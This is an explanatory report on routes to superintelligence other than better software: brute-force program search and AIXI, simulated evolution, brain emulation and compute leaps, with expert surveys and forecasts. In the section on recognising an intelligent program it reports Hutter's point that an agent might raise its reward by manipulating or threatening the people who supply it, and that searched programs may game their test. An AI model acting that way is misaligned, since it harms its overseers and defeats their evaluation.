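# Routes to superintelligence other than better software: brute-force search, simulated evolution, brain emulation and leaps in computing power

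## What counts as a route to superintelligence other than better software?

A superintelligence is a system that greatly outperforms the best humans in virtually every intellectual field. This follows the usual definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014). None exists yet. Chess programs have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, but they aren't considered superintelligent because they can only play chess. A human-level AI would only need to do most intellectual work at least as well as a typical human.

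Most forecasters expect superintelligence to come from steadily improving chips and better software, meaning algorithms and training methods that get more capability from the same computing power. The literature also describes other machine routes. Programmers with extremely fast hardware could search through possible programs more or less blindly until they found an intelligent one, or they could simulate a world and let intelligence evolve there. Neuroscientists could copy a human brain into software. Physicists could discover a way of computing that is vastly more powerful than today's chips, which would change what every other method can do.

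### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom distinguishes three forms that a superintelligence could take, and extra computing power does not buy them equally well.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. At a thousand times human speed, a year of thinking takes under nine hours. Laboratory experiments, deliveries and replies from people would still take as long as they do now, so the outside world would seem very slow to such a mind. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter for an online reading group, mentions that the system could partly avoid this problem by being very small or living in a virtual environment.

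A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing mind or organisation. Its builders can improve it by adding members or organising them better. It does best on work that can be split into parts.

A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, however long they take. The standard analogy is the gap between humans and other animals. A chimpanzee given a thousand times as long to think would still be unable to do algebra. *Quality superintelligence*, an encyclopedia entry by Pablo and Leo on the Effective Altruism Forum, also requires the system to be at least as fast as a typical human mind.

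If someone already has a program as capable as a person, ten times the hardware lets them run ten copies of it, or perhaps one copy ten times faster. The speedup is less certain. Sotala (2010), in *From Mostly Harmless to Civilization-Threatening*, points out that computers have been gaining power mainly by doing more things at once, which speeds up a mind only if its thinking divides into parallel pieces. Sotala is not very concerned about this, since the human brain is itself highly parallel.

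Copies have their own limits. A person working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people looking for it separately find it only a little sooner than one would. In the discussion beneath *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter claimed from four lists of major advances that output per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, which would mean that adding researchers achieves very little. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easier discoveries. The figures are informal, and neither side had data that could show which explanation was right, but the answer affects how useful a million copies of a competent mind would be.

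The quality of a program's thinking is harder to improve with computing power. Nobody knows what it would mean to multiply quality by ten, and running a mediocre program on a better machine does not make its reasoning deeper. In modern machine learning, however, larger training runs have repeatedly produced models that can do things their predecessors could not. Computing power does improve quality there, but only through a learning algorithm that somebody had to find first.

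Bostrom argues that the differences between the three forms of superintelligence matter less in the long run. They differ in direct reach, meaning the tasks each can do by itself, but each could eventually build the others, so their indirect reach is the same. A route that yields only fast or numerous human-grade minds therefore still counts as a route to superintelligence in the full sense. The argument assumes that enough human-grade thinking would solve the problem of designing a better mind, which seems plausible, though nobody has shown it.

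### What the other routes put in place of insight

An AI system's capability comes from algorithms, computing power and data. In today's leading systems, a training algorithm adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until the model's outputs fit the training examples or score highly on set tasks. Computing power limits how much adjustment is possible, and data determines what there is to learn. Each of the three can partly substitute for the others. For example, a better algorithm reaches the same capability with less computation, and a developer without one can sometimes compensate by using more computation.

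The other machine routes take this substitution to extremes. Brute-force search and simulated evolution use computation in place of insight into algorithms. In a brute-force search, the programmer supplies only a test that recognises success, and the computer tries candidates with little or no guidance about which are promising. In simulated evolution, the candidates that do best on the test become the parents of the next round, whose members inherit their features with some variation. Brain emulation relies on an unusual kind of data. Its engineers need to know how neurons behave and how a particular brain connects them, but they do not need a theory of why the resulting arrangement is intelligent.

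A leap in computing power differs from the other routes because its effect would depend on the programs available to run on the new hardware. A computer a trillion times faster than today's would not be intelligent if it only ran a spreadsheet. Sotala concluded that the further hardware advances before the first digital minds exist, the greater the advantage those minds will have once they are running, a point that recurs throughout this literature. A brain emulation completed when computers are barely adequate would think slowly and exist in a few copies. The same emulation completed decades later, on hardware with ample spare capacity, could run fast and in many copies almost at once.

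### Bostrom's list of paths

Bostrom's 2014 book lists five paths to superintelligence: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. Blind search and simulated evolution fall under artificial intelligence, as does the machine learning that now dominates the field. The book doesn't list a leap in computing power as a separate path, which makes sense because computing power is an input to several paths and cannot produce a mind alone.

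This report does not cover genetic enhancement (the main proposal for improving biological cognition), brain-computer interfaces or better organisations, because they improve existing people and institutions rather than building a machine intelligence.

### Units and some reference quantities

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one basic step of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of such steps per second, so it relates to FLOP as speed does to distance. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (a one followed by fifteen zeros) performs almost 10²⁰ FLOP in a day. Sources often write FLOP/s as "FLOPS", which is easy to mistake for a total.

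An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so three orders of magnitude are a factor of a thousand and twelve a factor of a trillion. Many estimates in this field are uncertain by several orders of magnitude, but they can still settle a question when the gap between the two quantities being compared is wider than the uncertainty in either.

Computing hardware has improved by several orders of magnitude since the older papers on these routes appeared. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) used Japan's K computer, then the world's most powerful supercomputer, as its benchmark, at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Nvidia's H100, a chip that AI companies bought in huge numbers in 2023 and 2024, has a specified peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. On paper, five H100s match the K computer. This somewhat overstates the chips'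 relative performance, because the H100 figure is for 8-bit numbers, which are much less precise than those supercomputers normally use.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, measures the world's supply of AI chips in H100-equivalents. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at about 20 million by the end of 2025, after a year in which the stock tripled. *AI chips*, a running list of the institute's findings, reports that capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026, which suggests a total of around 50 million by the end of 2026, or 10²³ FLOP/s. A second calculation gives nearly the same total. If the stock tripled in 2025, about 13 million of the 20 million were new that year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly additions have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so 2026 would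 add some 33 million, bringing the total to about 53 million.

Usable computing power is lower than the total sold. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* cautions that the unit is based on paper specifications, which real workloads may not reach, and that delivered chips take time to install. Of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025, perhaps 12 to 16 million were running.

Training compute is harder to estimate because developers seldom publish it for individual models. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI has found that frontier training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, but its data on closed models after early 2025 is limited, and extending the trend to the present may well give too high a figure. For a leading model of 2026, 10²⁶ FLOP seems a reasonable round number. The comparisons that follow would still hold if it were ten times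 too high or too low.

| Quantity | Rough size | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| A recent frontier training run | 10²⁶ FLOP | All the arithmetic used to train one leading model |
| The world's installed AI chips, end of 2026 | 10²³ FLOP/s | About 50 million H100-equivalents at peak 8-bit speed |
| A human brain | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s; 10¹⁵ is a common single figure | About 10¹¹ neurons, from very simple to electrically realistic neuron models |
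| The evolution of intelligence | 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s for one year, or about 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP in total | Shulman and Bostrom's range for simulating a billion years of nervous systems |

At peak speed, all the world's AI chips together could complete the training run in about 17 minutes, but each developer controls only a fraction of them. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers together had less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025.

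One H100's performance falls within the estimated range for the brain, and the world's stock would on paper supply enough arithmetic for between about a million and a billion brains. Nobody can run even one, because nobody has the program. On these figures, a shortage of arithmetic capacity is not holding up brain emulation, although far more detailed models of the brain would need far more of it.

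Simulating evolution, by contrast, would take far more computing power than exists. Even the bottom of Shulman and Bostrom's range is a hundred million times the combined computing rate of all installed AI chips, and the top is another thirteen orders of magnitude higher. If the stock of chips kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would reach the bottom figure in about 19 years, but money would run out long before then. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product, and the largest cloud companies have been increasing theirs by about 70% a year. At that pace, spending would equal today's entire gross world product in roughly nine years. A straightforward replay of evolution would therefore need either methods that use much less computation or a source of computing power that no current trend provides.

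### The competition from learned models

These routes also compete with models trained on ordinary AI chips, which already do a good deal of expert work and are improving quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks their progress with a measure called the time horizon. It gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled human. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time. On METR's original chart, that length doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the measurements and added tasks that would take humans far longer than the old ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue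 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

A model with a time horizon of one working day would succeed at only half of the tasks of that length, so such a horizon would not mean that it could replace a person for a day of any kind of work. The gains are clearest on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and performance was weaker on work that called for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. The training method is probably part of the reason. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics. In this method, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, which is much harder to do when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

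Even so, any slower route has to compete with that pace. A brain emulation project that takes twenty years must still be worth having after learned models have had another twenty years of development. AI may also be speeding up its own development. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study from the same month, which suggested that AI might be doubling the rate of AI progress at Anthropic, one of the leading developers.

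Search and evolution would not obviously overcome the weakness in judgement. Both need a test that tells good candidates from bad ones, and if nobody can write a reliable test of good judgement for reinforcement learning, nobody can write one for an evolving population either. A faithful copy of a human brain would avoid that problem because it would have whatever judgement the person had.

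## Which routes did experts expect to matter when surveyed?

Researchers have polled AI experts about the future of their field since at least 1972, nearly always about dates. A few polls also covered routes, but to human-level AI rather than superintelligence. In the largest of these, described in Müller and Bostrom (2016), *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, the median respondent gave a 75% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of reaching human level. If that estimate is right, any route to human-level AI is probably also a route to superintelligence.

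### Conference polls from 2006 to 2011

At AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 89 people voted on when we would understand the mental steps of the human brain well enough to simulate human thought on a machine. Of these, 25 said within 25 years (including five who said we already knew enough), 19 said within 50 years, 26 said a century or more, and 19 said never. We can learn little about brain emulation from these votes, because the question assumes that simulating thought requires a theory of how it works, which emulation does not need.

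*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports a more detailed survey of 21 participants at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence held in Washington in March 2009. All but four were actively doing AI research. The response rate is unknown. The researchers asked which kind of software the first human-level AIs would use. The options included neural networks, evolutionary learning, probability theory, a large knowledge base written by hand, and a design that integrates several techniques. A majority favoured integration. According to the researchers' magazine summary, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), no single technique had strong support from more than a few people, though probability theory did best. Evolutionary learning therefore had few backers. Blind search was not among the options.

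The questionnaire also covered whether human-level AI would need quantum computing or hypercomputing, the hypothetical computation of things that no ordinary computer could compute in any finite time. The magazine summary does not give the answers. Even a unanimous "no" would leave open whether a leap in computing power could bring human-level AI sooner.

*AGI-09 Survey*, a review by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, found that participants changed their predictions by only a few years when they imagined an extra $100 billion of funding (or $1 billion, on forms with a typo). Many thought that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated researchers, and doubted that money, and the computing power it buys, could replace insight. That now looks like a mistake. Developers have spent far more than $100 billion, much of it on computing power for larger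 versions of existing methods, and capabilities have risen with the spending. AI Impacts also warns that people who attend a conference on general AI are probably unusually optimistic about when it will arrive.

For *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) collected 35 forms at an Oxford conference in January 2011, a response rate of about 41%. They asked: "How similar will the first human-level machine intelligence be to the human brain?" Of the 32 people who answered, 8 expected it to be extremely close to biology, meaning a whole-brain emulation. Another 12 expected something substantially inspired by biology, and 12 expected something completely artificial. This result is statistically indistinguishable from an even split.

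That question suits this report better than most because people had to choose one answer about what would come first. The sample is the weak point. Sandberg and Bostrom call the poll informal and note that the participants had selected themselves and that some had come in groups whose members probably shared views. The two had also written a detailed roadmap for brain emulation in 2008, so their conference may well have attracted people who took the idea seriously.

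The same form had a space for any milestone that would make the respondent expect human-level AI within five years. Eight of the 24 published answers mention emulation or uploading, and seven of those name an animal. The animals include a simple mammal, a mouse, a dog and a monkey, and one respondent wanted an uploaded mammal with "carefully observed, realistic behavior". Someone who chose a mouse was assuming that the remaining steps would be quick, even though a human brain has around a thousand times as many neurons.

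Only one answer was mainly about hardware. It combined large-scale quantum computing, conventional computers offering an "exaflop per dollar" and toddler-level intelligence. If that means 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a dollar, the price of computing would still have to fall by a factor of around 15 million, because an H100 costs roughly $30,000 and provides about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

### The four-group survey of 2012 and 2013

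Müller and Bostrom sent their questionnaire to four groups between November 2012 and May 2013, and received 170 responses from 549 invitations (31%):

- People who had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI: 43 of 88 replied.
- Attendees of two conferences on artificial general intelligence: 72 of 111.
- Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence: about 26 of 250.
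- The 100 most-cited living AI authors: 29 of 100.

Anyone who belonged to two groups was invited once but counted in both. Respondents chose from a list the approaches they thought "might contribute the most" to developing a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They could tick as many as they liked.

| Approach (selected from 17 options) | Share ticking it |
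|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Cognitive architectures that integrate several abilities | 42.0% |
| Algorithms learned from brain research | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Very large datasets | 35.5% |
| Methods that nobody knew yet | 32.5% |
| Whole-brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Evolutionary methods | 29.0% |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |

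The percentages for all 17 options add up to about 470%, so the average respondent ticked between four and five. The 29% for emulation is therefore not comparable with the 25% from Oxford. A respondent could tick emulation because brain models might teach AI researchers something useful, while expecting a different kind of system to succeed first. Respondents could likewise tick evolutionary algorithms as a useful tool, since engineers also use them for narrow jobs such as tuning a design. Faster hardware helps almost every approach, so respondents could tick it without expecting a sudden leap in computing power.

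Emulation was the only option on which the four groups differed significantly. It was ticked by 46% of the general-AI conference attendees and none of the 29 most-cited authors who responded. By my arithmetic, about 33 of the roughly 49 people who ticked it were conference attendees, so the overall figure of 29% depends heavily on who was in the sample. The zero is unlikely to be due to chance, because if 29% of top authors had favoured emulation, the probability that none of the 29 would tick it is about 1 in 20,000. If the true share had been 10%, the probability would be about 1 in 20, so the survey could have missed a small minority.

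Some people may also have misread the list. About 30 respondents ticked "no method will ever contribute", which taken literally means that human-level AI will never be built. Yet only two said that the chance of its existing would never reach 10%. Perhaps many took the option to mean that no single method would be enough. Müller and Bostrom put little weight on the list, which they describe as an eclectic mix, included partly to get people thinking about what human-level AI would involve before they gave a date. People's preferred approaches also had no relevant correlation with the dates they predicted.

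Respondents spread their choices widely and did not single out the approach that now dominates, which is neural networks trained on huge datasets with fast hardware. Each of those three ingredients got between 35% and 40%, behind cognitive science and integrated cognitive architectures, which have contributed much less. The question was hard to judge at the time, because a neural network called AlexNet had won a major image-recognition contest only weeks before the first questionnaires went out. Given this result, I wouldn't read much into the ranking of emulation and evolution either.

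### The Uncertain Future

In *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) described The Uncertain Future, a website they built to turn a visitor's own beliefs into a forecast of when human-level AI would arrive. They thought futurists tended to tell one vivid story and become too confident in it, so the site asked for a probability distribution on each component of the forecast. It also showed published expert opinions for visitors who knew little about a topic.

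The site treated two kinds of AI separately. Neuromorphic AI was its name for a software copy of the human brain detailed enough to reproduce general intelligence. Non-neuromorphic AI is any other human-level AI. Visitors gave a distribution for the arrival of the second kind directly, but the site calculated the first from its ingredients. *A5 Math*, the site's explanation of the calculation, gives the probability of brain-copying AI in a given year as the product of three others:

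1. the probability that AI is possible in principle;
2. the probability that the best-funded project can afford enough hardware by that year;
3. the probability that neuroscience has advanced far enough by then.

The second of these depends on how much computing power a dollar buys, the project's budget, and how much computing power a brain model needs. Suppose a visitor's answers imply probabilities of 90%, 60% and 30% for 2040. The chance of brain-copying AI by then is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3, or about 16%. If the visitor also gives other AI a 40% chance by 2040, the chance of at least one kind is 1 − (0.84 × 0.6), or about 50%. The site's note *How your answers were used to produce the timeline above* acknowledges that this last step treats the two routes as independent.

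The model's main weakness is its assumption that the probabilities are independent. The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives an example of why this might be wrong. A working copy of the brain will need more hardware and more neuroscience if every neuron has to be modelled individually, and less of both if a coarse model is enough. The two conditions would then tend to be met together, so multiplying their probabilities gives too low an answer. In the most extreme version of the example above, neuroscience would be ready only in futures where the hardware was ready too, and the 16% would become 27%. Correlation between the two routes would instead make the answer from the final step too high, because futures with one kind of AI would more often have both.

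The model also treated the best-funded project's budget as unknown but constant until 2070. AI budgets have since grown enormously, which in the model would mean the hardware condition is met sooner. Still, separating hardware from neuroscience was a good idea, since a forecaster who is asked only for a date can easily miss that one of them is causing the delay. The site was a calculator rather than a survey, so it doesn't show what experts as a group believed.

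### Later surveys and forecasting questions

Later expert surveys are much larger but include less about routes. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked 2,778 AI researchers nearly the same questions as the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The questions are mostly about when AI will reach various milestones, how fast it will progress and what the consequences might be. Respondents also estimated how much slower recent progress would have been if computing costs had fallen only half as much. That question treats hardware as one input to ordinary AI research, and the answers can't be used to predict the effect of a sudden trillionfold leap in computing power.

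In *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route...?* (2016), volunteers on Metaculus, a website that scores forecasts for accuracy, estimate the chance that emulation will reach human level before any other kind of AI. In October 2025 the estimate was 1.3%, with 434 forecasters, little changed from 1.5% in December 2024. Under the rules in *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI*, the emulated human must be functioning, lasting and sane, must be based on direct simulation of the brain's connections, and must come before any other digital system matches most or all core human cognitive abilities. If nobody has achieved either by 2060, the question resolves as ambiguous, so the forecast is about which comes first, given that at least one arrives in time.

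Support for emulation was 25% among the Oxford attendees in 2011 and about 1% among the Metaculus forecasters in 2025, but the groups are too different for these figures to show how much opinion changed. Already in 2013, none of the top authors who responded ticked emulation. Some of the drop is probably real, given how well learned models have done since 2011. I would also not distinguish between 1% and 3% here, because forecasters may wait decades to find out whether they were right and so have little incentive to refine a small number.

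Forecasters can doubt that emulation will come first and still think it possible. On another Metaculus question, *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019), the estimate from 173 forecasters was November 2073 as of October 2025. A smaller group of 41 estimated that running the first emulation would cost about $7,620 per hour of its subjective time, with a range from $138 to $381,000. At the central figure, it would cost more than almost any human expert.

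I am not aware of a comparable survey or forecasting question about blind search, or about human-level AI evolving in a simulated world. Judgments about those routes have to rely almost entirely on arguments and computing estimates.

### How much have forecasters misjudged AI progress?

There is reason to distrust expert predictions here. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 95 published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The experts contradicted each other considerably, and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had already failed. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that it was 15 to 25 years away. These predictions were about dates, but I see no reason to expect experts to be much better at choosing between routes that nobody has completed.

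More recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. This was higher than most forecasts, but models had reached 94% by September.

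The forecasts were furthest off on research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

Todd scored experts' forecasts of the speed of progress, not their choice of route. Experts who underestimated learned models presumably also overestimated the chance that another route would reach human level first, so even the low forecasts for emulation look a little too high. But the 2073 date for a full brain emulation could be much too late if AI systems take over a large share of the work in neuroscience and chip design.

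## Could a fast enough computer find an intelligent program by brute force?

A computer with unlimited computing power and a reliable test of intelligence could find an intelligent program by brute force, if one exists. Every program is a string of bits, so the computer would eventually reach an intelligent one by trying all strings in order of length. Mathematicians have been refining this idea since the 1960s, and their results make it possible to calculate how far a real search would get.

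### Solomonoff induction and Levin search

The theory began in 1964 with Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction. Suppose a machine has printed 0101010101 and we want to predict the next digit. Infinitely many programs print that string, but they differ in what they print next. Solomonoff's method uses all of them, giving a program of *l* bits a weight of 2⁻ˡ, the chance of writing it by flipping a coin for each bit. If "repeat 01 forever" takes 20 bits and "print 01 five times, then print ones forever" takes 30, the first program gets 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times the weight of the second. Under this weighting, the next digit is much more likely to be 0 than 1.

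In Solomonoff induction, the probability of a string is the sum of the weights of all programs whose output begins with it. Hutter (2003) shows in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that predictions made this way improve quickly. If a 20-bit program generates the sequence, the squared errors add up to less than 7, however long the sequence is. But nobody can compute the probabilities exactly, because some programs run forever without printing anything, and no general procedure can identify them all.

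In 1973 Leonid Levin published a method for finding a program that solves a given problem, whereas Solomonoff induction only makes predictions. Levin search works on problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. It runs all programs at once, gives each program of *l* bits a share 2⁻ˡ of the computing time, checks every answer and stops at the first correct one. According to *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017), the search takes at most 2ˡ × *t*, where *l* is the length of the best program in bits and *t* is the time it takes to run that program and check its answer. If *t* is one second, the search takes up to 12 days when the best program has 20 bits, and up to 37 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe, when it has 60.

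*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes an algorithm that avoids that multiplying factor. The algorithm spends 10% of its time searching all possible mathematical proofs for ones that show a program solves the problem within a certain time limit, 10% calculating those limits, and 80% running the program with the lowest limit found so far. If the limits are quick to calculate, then on large enough inputs the algorithm takes only about five times as long as the fastest program with such a proof.

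However, Hutter's method also needs a fixed number of extra steps, which roughly doubles with every bit added to the proof. For a proof of 1,000 characters, or about 8,000 bits, that number has more than 2,400 digits. Hutter admits that such constants are tremendous, and adds that the theorem does not help at all with poorly specified problems. It therefore would not help find an intelligent program, because that problem is very poorly specified.

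### AIXI and AIXItl

Hutter's best-known proposal, AIXI, extends Solomonoff induction from prediction to action. An AIXI agent interacts with its environment in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action *a* and receives a percept *x*, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward *r*. If the present cycle is number *k* and the last one is number *m*, the agent chooses its action by this formula:

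aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(xₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(xₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ(q) 2⁻ˡ

The symbol in brackets after each operator shows what it ranges over. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- **Σ(q) 2⁻ˡ** adds up the Solomonoff weights of possible worlds. Each *q* is a program of *l* bits that would have produced everything the agent has observed so far, given its past actions, and would go on to produce one particular future.
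- **(rₖ + … + rₘ)** is the total reward the agent would collect in that future.
- **Each Σ(x)** adds up the results for every percept the world might send back, so likelier percepts count for more.
- **Each max(a)** assumes that the agent will choose the best action available at that later point.
- **arg max(aₖ)** picks the present action with the highest expected total.

The formula contains nothing about physics, language or people, so the agent would have to learn about them from its percepts. Hutter argues that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but it relies on Solomonoff induction, which is uncomputable, so nobody can build it.

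Hutter therefore constructed a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most *l* bits that take at most *t* steps per cycle. It works as follows:

1. Before the first cycle, write out every string of a chosen length and keep those that are valid proofs that some program never overestimates its future reward.
2. Discard any of these programs that are longer than *l* bits.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining program for up to *t* steps to get an action and an estimate of future reward.
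4. Take the action that comes with the highest estimate.

Each cycle takes about *t* × 2ˡ steps. For programs of 1,000 bits, the length of a sentence or two of text, 2ˡ is about 10³⁰¹. Checking the proofs beforehand takes even longer, since a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program. By its own measure of estimated reward, AIXItl is at least as good as every program within the limits that has a short enough proof. If any program within those limits outperforms human intelligence, Hutter expects AIXItl to do so too, given enough extra time.

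### How long a program could blind search reach?

A blind search has to try about 2ˡ programs to cover those of *l* bits, so each doubling of computing power lets it cover programs only one bit longer. By one physicist's estimate, the observable universe can have performed about 10¹²⁰ elementary operations since the Big Bang, which is roughly 2³⁹⁹. If each operation had tested a complete program, the search would have covered programs of up to about 400 bits, or 50 characters of ordinary text, slightly more than the 45 or so needed for a one-line Python function that computes factorials.

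Real tests need far more than one operation. At the common estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a human brain, testing one second of human-like thought would take 10¹⁵ operations. A program that had to learn like a child for five years before it showed any promise would take about 10²³ operations to test. The table gives the approximate length of the longest programs a blind search could cover completely.

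| Computing budget | One operation per program | 10¹⁵ operations per program | 10²³ operations per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the world's AI chips for a year (3 × 10³⁰) | 100 bits | 50 bits | 25 bits |
| The same chips, a trillion times faster | 140 bits | 90 bits | 65 bits |
| The observable universe so far (10¹²⁰) | 400 bits | 350 bits | 320 bits |

A trillionfold speedup adds 40 bits, or five characters, and even an ideal quantum search would only double the reachable length.

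The human genome has about 3 billion letters. There are four possible letters, so each takes two bits, and the whole genome takes about 6 billion bits. Most of it probably has little to do with intelligence, but even if only one part in 10,000 mattered, that would be 600,000 bits, about 1,500 times the limit for the whole universe. The comparison is loose, because a genome needs a cell to read it and the brain it builds needs a childhood of experience to learn from. An engineer might also find a much shorter design, but it would have to fit into about 400 bits, the information in 200 letters of DNA, for blind search to find it.

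Evolution did produce the genome, and it used far less computation than the whole universe could perform. Shulman and Bostrom's highest estimate for replaying the evolution of nervous systems is about 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. With that much computation, a blind search could try every program only up to 170 bits long. Evolution got much further because it kept partial successes and built on them.

One objection is that an intelligent program might be very short. AIXItl is such a program in a sense, since its length grows only with the logarithm of its limits on time, program size and proof size. But it is short because it leaves all the work to run time, when it has to do a brute-force search of its own. A search in order of length might well find something like AIXItl before it found any intelligent program that ran at a useful speed. A useful program would have to be both short enough to find and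 fast enough to run, and nobody knows whether one exists below 400 bits.

### How would anyone recognise an intelligent program?

A search also needs a test that picks out the right program. Hutter points out that unlimited computing power would make it trivial to play perfect chess but not to drive a car. The rules of chess define winning, whereas defining good driving precisely is itself difficult. Hutter calls running all possible programs a well-known, elementary idea, like the monkeys at typewriters, and considers the rule for selecting among the programs the crucial part of AIXItl.

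Some of the difficulties are manageable. A program that guesses at random passes a test of *b* yes-or-no questions with probability 2⁻ᵇ, so a search through 2⁴⁰⁰ programs needs well over 400 independent questions to exclude lucky guesses, which is long for an exam but feasible. Memorised answers are not a serious problem either, because a 400-bit program is too small to store the answers to a 10,000-question exam.

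The greater danger is a program that scores well for the wrong reason. It might exploit a scoring error, or do well on every question the test designers thought of and badly on everything else. Hutter notes that a sufficiently intelligent agent might raise its reward by manipulating or threatening the people who provide it. Blind search makes such failures more likely than ordinary engineering does, because it tries every program that could pass the test, without favoring the kind the designers intended.

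Proofs would help only if the goal had already been defined formally. A mathematician can prove that a program sorts lists correctly because "sorted" has an exact definition. Nobody has defined good scientific judgement precisely enough to prove that a program has it.

### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A language with a built-in command for "behave intelligently" would make the target program one command long, but only because somebody had already built the intelligence into the language. Theorists call the language a reference machine. For Solomonoff induction, the choice of language makes little difference in the long run. A translator from one language to another has a fixed length, so switching languages adds at most a fixed amount to the total error.

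Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that AIXI has no such protection. They constructed a language in which one of the simplest-looking worlds gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from a chosen policy, such as doing nothing. An AIXI agent that uses this language follows the policy as long as its expected reward stays above a small threshold, so it never finds out that the punishment does not exist. If the policy is to predict only every third digit of a sequence correctly, the agent does worse than it would by guessing.

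Leike and Hutter agree that such strange languages are unnatural choices, but no one has managed to define a natural one. Markus Müller tried in 2010 by looking for a stable average over all languages, and proved that none exists. Another suggestion is to require short translators to and from some standard language, but then someone has to choose the standard. The requirement might also still allow the bad language, which needs only ten extra bits to run programs written for the good one when the reward threshold is 0.001.

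A better reply is to make the agent explore more. One modified agent eventually performs well on average whatever language it uses, but it has to try actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous, which is a bad trade-off when mistakes can be irreversible. In program search, designers always put some knowledge into the choice of language, and a search that looks blind may depend heavily on that knowledge.

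### An agent inside the world it models

AIXI also assumes a clean separation between the agent and its environment. Hutter's formal model treats them as two machines that exchange symbols but cannot access each other's working memory. A real computer is part of the world, so someone can unplug it and its own actions can damage it. AIXI's hypotheses are all computable programs, but AIXI itself is not computable, so no hypothesis can contain an exact copy of the agent. Such an agent might never properly understand that destroying its hardware would end its thinking. Researchers call this the problem of embedded agency.

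Hutter discusses a robot that works perfectly until its battery runs out. It then receives no more reward, but it has no chance to learn from the mistake. Hutter proposes building in some basic abilities, as evolution did with reflexes in animals. Researchers have also described hypothetical devices called reflective oracles that would let an agent reason about worlds containing agents as powerful as itself. No ordinary computer could implement one exactly.

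This problem is worse for AIXI as an ideal than for program search as a method. A search that tested candidates in worlds where they could break themselves would discard those that did, but its designers would have to think of including that danger in the test.

### Searches that have worked

Researchers have run many smaller searches for good moves, formulas and programs. The closest to the theory is described in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010), which presents the first approximation to AIXI that a computer could run. The approximation replaces the sum over all programs with a mixture of simple models that predict the next percept from the last few, and it samples possible futures instead of examining all of them. The agent learned several small problems with chance and hidden information, and Veness and colleagues call the results encouraging.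 It could learn them because its designers had narrowed the possible worlds to a set they knew how to search.

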